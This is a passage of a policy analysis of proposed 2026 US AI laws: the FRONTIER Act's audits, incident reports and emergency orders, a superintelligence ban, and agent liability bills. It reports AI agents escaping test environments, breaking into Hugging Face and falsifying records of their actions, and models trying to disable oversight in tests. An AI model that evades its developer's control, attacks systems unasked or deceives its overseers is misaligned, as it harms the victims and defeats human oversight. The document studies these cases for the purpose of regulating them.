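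The verification organization would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the organization what it plans to do about any faults, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the organization would have to issue a new report within seven days.

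If a model fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Otherwise, the bill doesn't expressly require a company to follow the auditor's recommendations or to wait for a favourable report before release. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the effect of the audits would depend largely on how demanding those rules are.

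Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of licensed auditing, welcomed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing auditors can keep improving their methods. Fathom also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Competition could also reward lenient auditors, because each developer chooses its own. The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified fail the standard, unless the auditor had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax auditor might keep its licence for years before anyone had proof of a failure. Lawsuits by victims could not make up for this, because the bill gives auditors immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or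 serious physical injury.

The system would also take time to start. If Congress enacted the bill in January 2027 and the department licensed the first auditor in October, very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire one.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

The bill uses one definition for events that a developer must report and a much stricter one for risks that justify a suspension.

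A "catastrophic risk" has two parts, scale and conduct. In scale, one incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The conduct can be any of the following:

- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
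- Without such oversight, it does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the harm need not have happened. The list also deals with part of the problem that AI agents pose for criminal law, because officials would not have to show what the model intended in cases of cyberattack or evasion of control. Murder and theft are harder because they normally depend on a person's state of mind, and officials would have to decide what the equivalent is for an agent.

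A "critical safety incident" must be reported. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

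California's SB 53 uses almost the same language on deception as the FRONTIER Act, but it counts loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would require reports of many near misses that SB 53 does not. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California law.

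The bill does not define loss of control. If the Commerce Department used the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers would report only the most extreme cases. The definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill would cover almost any departure from instructions. Companies would need to know how the department defines the term before they could train staff to recognise a reportable event.

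A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. A business that only uses someone else's model would have no duty to report an incident or tell the developer about it, so the 72 hours might not begin until long after a customer's agent had caused an incident.

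### The emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore act before any harm occurs, which is valuable if the harm would be irreversible. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires that an incident has already happened.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too pressing. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require.

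A company that received a provisional order on 1 March would have until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. If the company requested one on the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, so the Secretary might have only five days to issue a final one.

Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore shut down a company's main product for up to 45 days without ordinary court review. Afterwards, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would remain in force unless the judge decided otherwise.

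An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a company from making small changes to a suspended model and releasing it under a new name. Covering those later models makes particular sense for misalignment, since a model trained on another's outputs may pick up its faults. But the order would not bind someone who had independently downloaded an open-weight model.

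Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is about 18% of average daily revenue. The penalty for individuals is the stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, could face up to ten years in prison. Violations of the reporting and auditing rules carry fines of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general who opt in to the scheme could sue to collect them.

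The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June, members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls on Anthropic's models. The clause would give companies more certainty, but an administration could still try to use export law by citing another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

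The clause could also conflict with Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act. Under the clause, no other law would authorise a shutdown on grounds of imminent catastrophe unless it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act, and their bill does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order based on the danger of a catastrophe. The two departments would need to divide their work clearly before an emergency.

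### Why the Hugging Face breach would require a report but perhaps not a shutdown

The breach fits the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules better than those of the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI, as the developer of the models, would have to report it. Hugging Face, the victim, could also report it but would not have to. Since members of the public can report confidentially, Hugging Face could have done so before it knew whose agents had attacked.

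Loss of control is the trigger that fits best, because OpenAI's agents obtained internet access that the company had not given them and broke into another business. The bill has no general exclusion for testing, so it would not matter that the attack began during an evaluation. It also would not matter much that an unreleased model did most of the hacking. The bill requires reports to state whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if only released models counted.

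The wording elsewhere in the bill supports this. Section 9, on state law, mentions "loss of control over a deployed model", while the definition of a critical safety incident is not limited to deployed models. When drafters include a word in one place and omit it in another, courts often assume that they did so deliberately. OpenAI could still argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time. That argument would be hard to accept for the period when OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, but it remains possible because the bill does not define "loss of control".

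The case for the other triggers is weaker. Hugging Face reported access to internal data and credentials, not theft of a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The agents did try to falsify records of their actions, and the exclusion for tests would not protect OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception and this one tested hacking. But the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and the department would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

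If OpenAI first learned of its models' role on 21 July, its report would have been due by 24 July, compared with 5 August under the AI Kill Switch Act. The earlier escapes may matter more. OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of test environments in May, and if those cases also counted as loss of control, a federal official might have known about the pattern two months before the attack.

The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand documents after a report, but for a company as large as OpenAI, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by a licensed auditor with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Such an assessment would be close to the independent investigations METR wanted after the summer's incidents.

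An emergency order would be harder to justify. The breach meets the conduct requirement of the definition in two ways, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But it does not clearly meet the scale requirement, under which the Secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that OpenAI's continued work on the models would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

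The Secretary would have a reasonable argument. Roughly 700 agents had joined an attack that nobody ordered, and they could have caused far greater losses by attacking a payment network or a power company. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. OpenAI would answer that this reading leaves the word "imminent" without meaning, and that the models posed little danger once it had stopped the test and repaired the containment. A court would probably want evidence of a specific route to large-scale harm.

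It makes sense in principle for the two standards to differ. Officials should hear about many more incidents than warrant a shutdown, and companies would have a strong reason to hide incidents if every report could lead to a suspension. Short of a shutdown, however, the bill gives the government few ways to make a company fix a serious but not yet catastrophic fault, a weakness that Fathom wanted to address.

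Some members also wanted the bill to address the cause of the breach. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, sought to add language on containing models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the breach in the bill's announcement, saying that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

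### What the states would lose

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

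The word "new" makes this less certain, because it could refer to obligations that go beyond the federal ones or only to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law. Under the second reading, SB 53 would survive. But the bill also bars states from enforcing such requirements, which suggests Congress had existing laws in mind, and courts would probably give weight to the sponsors' stated aim.

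A larger problem is that California could lose the power to enforce its rules months before the federal ones replaced them. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would not need a federal safety framework for another year, and the department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system.

The clause also protects every AI developer, including those exempt from the federal duties because they train models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of these smaller models started attacking other companies' computers, federal law would not require its developer to report the attacks, and states could not pass laws requiring such reports.

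States might keep the power to shut down a model. The three areas do not include shutdowns, and the clause that makes the Commerce Department's procedure exclusive binds only federal officials. California could arguably still adopt its expert panel's proposal for a state shutdown power. A developer would argue that such a power interferes with the federal scheme, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

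Supporters of preemption say that companies need one set of rules. Houchin warned in June against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the July bill as an alternative to a patchwork, even though it would displace his own state's law. The argument is stronger as a prediction than as a description of current law, because the three state laws are closely related and a large developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. Compliance would cost more if more states wrote laws with incompatible definitions, deadlines or auditing systems.

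The main labour federation, the AFL-CIO, rejected any attempt to restrict the states' power to act. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that states had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. Both were responding to the June draft, which displaced more state law than the FRONTIER Act, but their point about speed also applies to the Act. Agents' behaviour has changed considerably within a single year, and a permanent federal ceiling would prevent the states from responding in these areas even if Congress failed to act.

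State officials have objected too. Weiser threatened to sue over the executive order, and Broadband Breakfast reported separate objections from the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general receive incident reports and sue under federal law, so states would keep a role in enforcement but not in writing the rules.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

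In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside evaluations, and it would override state rules on the same three subjects. It would also protect whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not. The June draft had included such protections. Their omission from the July bill is significant because employees are often the first to know that a company has failed to report an incident.

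The main difference is who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other federal body could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
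| Who orders a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What must be shown | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries |
| When a court is involved | After the order | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before any suspension |

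Anthropic's list of dangers is also shorter. It would cover only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The last two would still cover misaligned agents, but the list apparently omits models that help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

There are good reasons to involve a judge. A suspension could cost a company billions of dollars, and an administration could threaten one to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic experienced this kind of power in June, when the export controls led it to withdraw two models. A court would require evidence and could refuse a request made for political reasons.

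The drawback of requiring a judge's approval first is delay, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a single weekend. Judges can issue temporary orders very quickly, but the government would first have to gather enough evidence, most of which the company would hold. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay but allows a suspension of up to 45 days with almost no access to a court. A provisional order that took effect at once and went before a judge within a few days would address much of the concern on both sides.

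Safety advocates criticised the draft heavily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and linked to other critics, including Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and could discourage Congress from passing stronger rules later. The first claim is plausible because the draft would remove powers that other agencies might use, such as export controls, and replace them with one that requires a high standard of proof.

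The draft also appeared inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier positions. The company had lobbied against preemption in 2025, and CNA quotes its June 2026 statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Whether the company contradicted itself depends on whether its own bill would count as a strong federal law.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected "sensible" policies it had advocated since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable", and said that it went further than other frontier laboratories had. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the criticism put the company on the defensive. By 20 October, Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, according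 to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Trahan's revision

Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December, as part of a larger AI package. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat concerned about AI systems that pursue unintended objectives, also wanted Obernolte's legislation to pass.

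In November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan began to rework the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal rules. The federal rules would then set a minimum instead of a maximum. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident would override a state's 15-day deadline but not a 24-hour one.

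Comparing the laws would be harder if, for example, a state set a shorter deadline but defined incidents more narrowly. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Companies would also face the variety of state rules that preemption was supposed to prevent.

Trahan's version would also widen the rules on incident reporting. It would give developers new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI systems to develop new models with little human involvement. The July bill already requires large developers to send the government summaries of risks from internal use. A duty specific to recursive self-improvement could reveal how much an AI system had contributed to a new model and whether people had checked its work. This matters for misalignment because a model that designs training tasks or scores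 answers could pass its faults on to its successor, and developers might not notice until the new model was in use.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In July his office had presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard", a promise her revision would largely give up.

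She may not need his support to pass a bill in the House next year. But in the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats and would need at least four Republicans to end debate. Some of those Republicans may insist on a ceiling, or at least a temporary one like the three-year limit in the June draft.

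## Bills to ban superintelligence, September to November 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Two other Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, have related proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let companies keep building more capable models, subject to safeguards.

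### The argument for prohibition

The argument for a ban starts from the difficulty of knowing what goals a model acquired in training, since a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. With current systems, people can usually correct a mistake by retraining the model or switching it off. A system much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion might prevent both. If its goals were wrong, the first serious failure could be permanent, and incident reports, lawsuits and shutdown orders would come too late. On this view, the only safe time to act is before anyone builds such a system.

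Sanders asked in an interview whether people really want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AP that the companies themselves see a good chance that human life ends if they succeed, and he compared their work to Russian roulette.

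The sponsors also rely on the summer's incidents. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach. The breach is good evidence that agents can pursue unintended goals without their developer noticing. It is weaker evidence that people could not correct a more capable system, because the investigators' summary did not describe any agent sabotaging a shutdown. That part of the argument is a prediction that nobody can safely test on a superintelligence.

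The argument also supports a ban only for as long as nobody can verify a system's goals. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier Sanders bill, quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. The Sanders–Casar ban has no such end point, so even if the problem were solved, the ban would remain in force until Congress passed a law to repeal it.

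### How the bill defines superintelligence

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as either AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. So a system that was worse than people at most things would still be illegal if it could, for example, seize control of a country's weapons.

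The sponsors' first version was broader because it did not require a system to exceed people in most domains. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in early September, included systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that writes, translates and programs as well as a person would arguably have met that test.

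The newer wording still leaves open which people to compare the system with. A model that beat the average adult at 70 out of 100 kinds of mental work, but leading specialists at only 15, would be a superintelligence under the first comparison but not the second. The result would also depend on how officials divided mental work into domains. If they counted every programming language as a separate domain, a model good at coding could reach a majority much more easily.

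### Do the models of 2026 already have the forbidden traits?

The bill would also ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

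Some systems of 2026 appear to have at least one of these traits.

| Trait | Evidence from 2026 | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised cyberattacks | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems | Almost certainly |
| Deceiving people | OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions | Probably, although the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive |
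| Evading shutdown | The Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry said that models had tried to disable their oversight in controlled tests | Unclear if a failed attempt is not enough |
| Recursive self-improvement | The sponsors say that AI can automate research to build smarter AI | Depends on how much human involvement the definition allows |
| Help with weapons | The sponsors say that AI has created new viruses | Depends on whether designing a virus amounts to helping with a weapon |

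The main objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) is that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

The strength of the objection depends on whether a system would be banned for having just one of the traits. The sponsors' summaries do not specify how many are required, but their wording suggests that one is enough. Casar said the bill would halt dangerous capabilities "such as" developing biochemical weapons "or" developing new AI in place of humans, and the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described a ban on systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Under that reading, the models that broke into other companies' computers would be illegal. If a system had to show every trait, the provision might not cover any 2026 model.

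Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats several similar traits as part of the definition of superintelligence. Roll Call and HK01 describe them as a separate category, which fits the sponsors' announcement better. The distinction could determine whether a model is destroyed or modified. According to the sponsors' release, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company whose model could hack would probably have a chance to change it.

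Some of these capabilities would be hard to remove without losing something useful. A model needs the same skills to break into a network without permission as it does to test one with permission, which banks and hospitals hire people to do. The ban would be easier to justify if it applied to a model's tendency to attack without authorisation rather than its ability to, but officials would find a tendency harder to measure. Deception raises a similar problem, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

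### What the bill would only pause

The pause would apply to AI systems whose training used at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The new department could adjust this threshold every year. The EU uses the same threshold to impose safety duties, and the FRONTIER Act's is ten times higher. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay in use if they had none of the banned traits.

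The rule against modification could hinder repairs. If a released model were found during the pause to break into other computers, its developer would normally try to correct this with further training. Unless the bill makes an exception, the developer would have to withdraw the model or rely on external filters. The sponsors presumably want companies to remove dangerous capabilities, but the department meant to supervise this work would not yet be running.

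The pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The sponsors' summaries give no deadline. The president would appoint the department's secretary, and an advisory board of scientists would assist. A president who left posts empty would prolong the pause, and Congress could do the same by withholding money. A president who opposed regulation would have a reason to hire quickly and issue weak rules.

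Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it publicly. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could inspect models and order companies to disconnect them from the internet, change them or disable them. These powers would apply much earlier in development than those in the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, which would leave companies free to train models and use them internally.

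The pause might have prevented the Hugging Face breach if it had begun early enough. OpenAI could not lawfully have trained the unreleased model that did most of the hacking if the pause had already been in force and the training exceeded the threshold. If the model had existed before the pause began, the pause might not have stopped the test, because an evaluation is not clearly training, modification or deployment. The ban on precursor traits could still have applied, but OpenAI might not have known that the model had those traits until the attack.

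### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Company decision-makers and people unaffiliated with a company could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide. The sponsors compare this penalty with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that employees who are not decision-makers could instead face a ten-year ban from the industry.

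Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build a superintelligence, or what the AI system intended. An executive who continued a training run after engineers warned that the model was evading shutdown commands would clearly risk prosecution. The FRONTIER Act's maximum sentence is half as long and applies only to wilful violations.

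Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. This penalty would deter a rich company more than a daily fine would, but a court might hesitate to dissolve a large employer over a disputed measurement.

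Such severe penalties need a clear definition of what is banned. American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is illegal, and developers could reasonably say they don't know when a model exceeds people in "most domains". The department could reduce the problem by publishing specific tests. Until then, cautious companies would probably keep their models well below the limit, which the bill's supporters might see as an advantage.

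### Khanna's planned bill and El-Sayed's framework

Only one of the three proposals, the Sanders–Casar bill, had reached Congress as legislative text by mid-November. Khanna, a California Democrat who also co-sponsored that bill, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, has issued a policy framework but cannot introduce a bill until he takes office in January.

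Khanna's bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards was in place. It would restrict a particular way of building AI rather than intelligence in general. Officials could examine a company's records to see who designed a new model and who checked the work, which is easier than comparing a model with humanity in every domain. But AI systems already help people write software, so the bill would have to specify how much help is too much. An AI system that writes half the training code for a model designed by engineers is not obviously improving itself. The changes Representative Trahan is considering for the FRONTIER Act would instead allow such work, with audits and disclosure.

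Khanna would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Another offence, "crimes against humanity", would cover deploying an AI model that results in the destruction of civilian populations. In international law, crimes against humanity normally require knowledge of an attack on civilians. As Crowell & Moring describe it, Khanna's version depends on the result, so it could apply to a developer who intended no harm. This offence could help only as a deterrent, because any prosecution would come after the disaster. The penalties for disabling safeguards would apply earlier and are probably more useful.

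El-Sayed built on the Sanders–Casar proposal. His framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent AI safety agency and require companies to report breaches. An independent agency might be harder for a president to control than a cabinet department, depending on how Congress designed it and what the courts allowed.

### The objections

In a blog post at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a pause or ban and proposed slower development. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that it has great benefits and can be made safe. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor,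 and that the government have authority to block unsafe models.

Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. A waiting period helps only if the developer or outside testers can find the fault before the period ends. Ninety days might be plenty of time to discover that a model cheats on tests, but testers might need far longer if the model can recognise when someone is testing it.

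**Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer.** President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China by a lot. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements official US policy and use tools such as export controls to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence. Sanders urged Trump to work on limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

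The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, the country that built one first would gain nothing, and a Chinese system would be as dangerous to China as to the United States. If developers can solve the control problem, as Amodei believes, it matters a great deal which country builds one first. An American lead would leave some time for negotiation, but a unilateral ban would start reducing that time as soon as it took effect. The case for the bill is therefore much stronger if China agrees to verifiable limits.

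Domestic enforcement would be difficult too. Officials can find and inspect the data centres that large training runs need, but they would miss dangerous systems that need less computation and open-weight models that people modify at home. The prison terms for unaffiliated individuals seem to address this, though investigators would first have to find out what a person was running on private computers.

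Casar answered the objection about lost benefits by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using released models without banned traits and develop smaller ones. They would not have access to improved general models during the pause, which might delay some treatments. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because the pause has no fixed length.

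Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Amodei later said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Casar objects to relying on voluntary measures, arguing that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

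### Who supports a ban

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House sponsor, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development.

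Advocates of regulation disagree about how far it should go. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". A new group, Irreplaceable, wants to go further and halt all frontier AI development. In early December it launched a campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, costing at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

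The clearest Republican sympathy comes from outside Congress. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended a September conference on AI alongside Sanders, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that both men also oppose data centres. AP found that some Republicans in Congress had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down, but apart from Sanders, the sponsors named in coverage of the superintelligence bill are Democrats.

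Trump said in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he had just told officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. He would still be very unlikely to sign the bill. An executive order from his administration already rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, and the bill would require something close to that.

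In late November, the House bill was still in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill was still in the Commerce Committee. Both will lapse in January. Even the new Democratic majorities could not override a veto without many Republican votes. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency.

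## Liability and security standards for AI agents, September and October 2026

Some members of Congress wanted to ban the most advanced AI, while others asked who should pay when existing agents do damage. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law to companies whose agents break into computers. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help victims sue developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September, would have the government write security standards for organisations that use agents.

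### Why the hacking law misses a misaligned agent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims who lose at least $5,000 sue, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Because the law requires intent, it protects someone who opens the wrong system by mistake. But when an agent breaks in unasked, there may be no person who intended the access. For example, OpenAI told its agents to hack within a test, not to enter Hugging Face's computers. The law also punishes people who cause damage recklessly, but only if they gained access on purpose.

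Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent as a separate culprit, but this principle doesn't supply the missing intent.

Employers often have to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, and some scholars want to apply the same rule to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable under this rule only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so it is unclear how it could commit a tort.

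### Negligence and product liability

Victims can sometimes win damages without proving intent. In a negligence case, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. In a strict product liability case, they must show that a product was defective, and the maker may have to pay even if it was careful.

Negligence and product liability claims both face problems when an agent causes the harm. A victim claiming negligence needs to show what a careful developer would have done, but the company holds most of the evidence. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are the usual result of a computer break-in. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability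 claims against a chatbot company go forward but did not decide whether the company was liable.

Some plaintiffs are already suing OpenAI under existing law. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case and cites its published technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar new models that lack safeguards approved by a third party.

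Hawley had tried to write a federal product liability law a year earlier. He and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists four grounds for suing a developer:

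- The system has a defective design.
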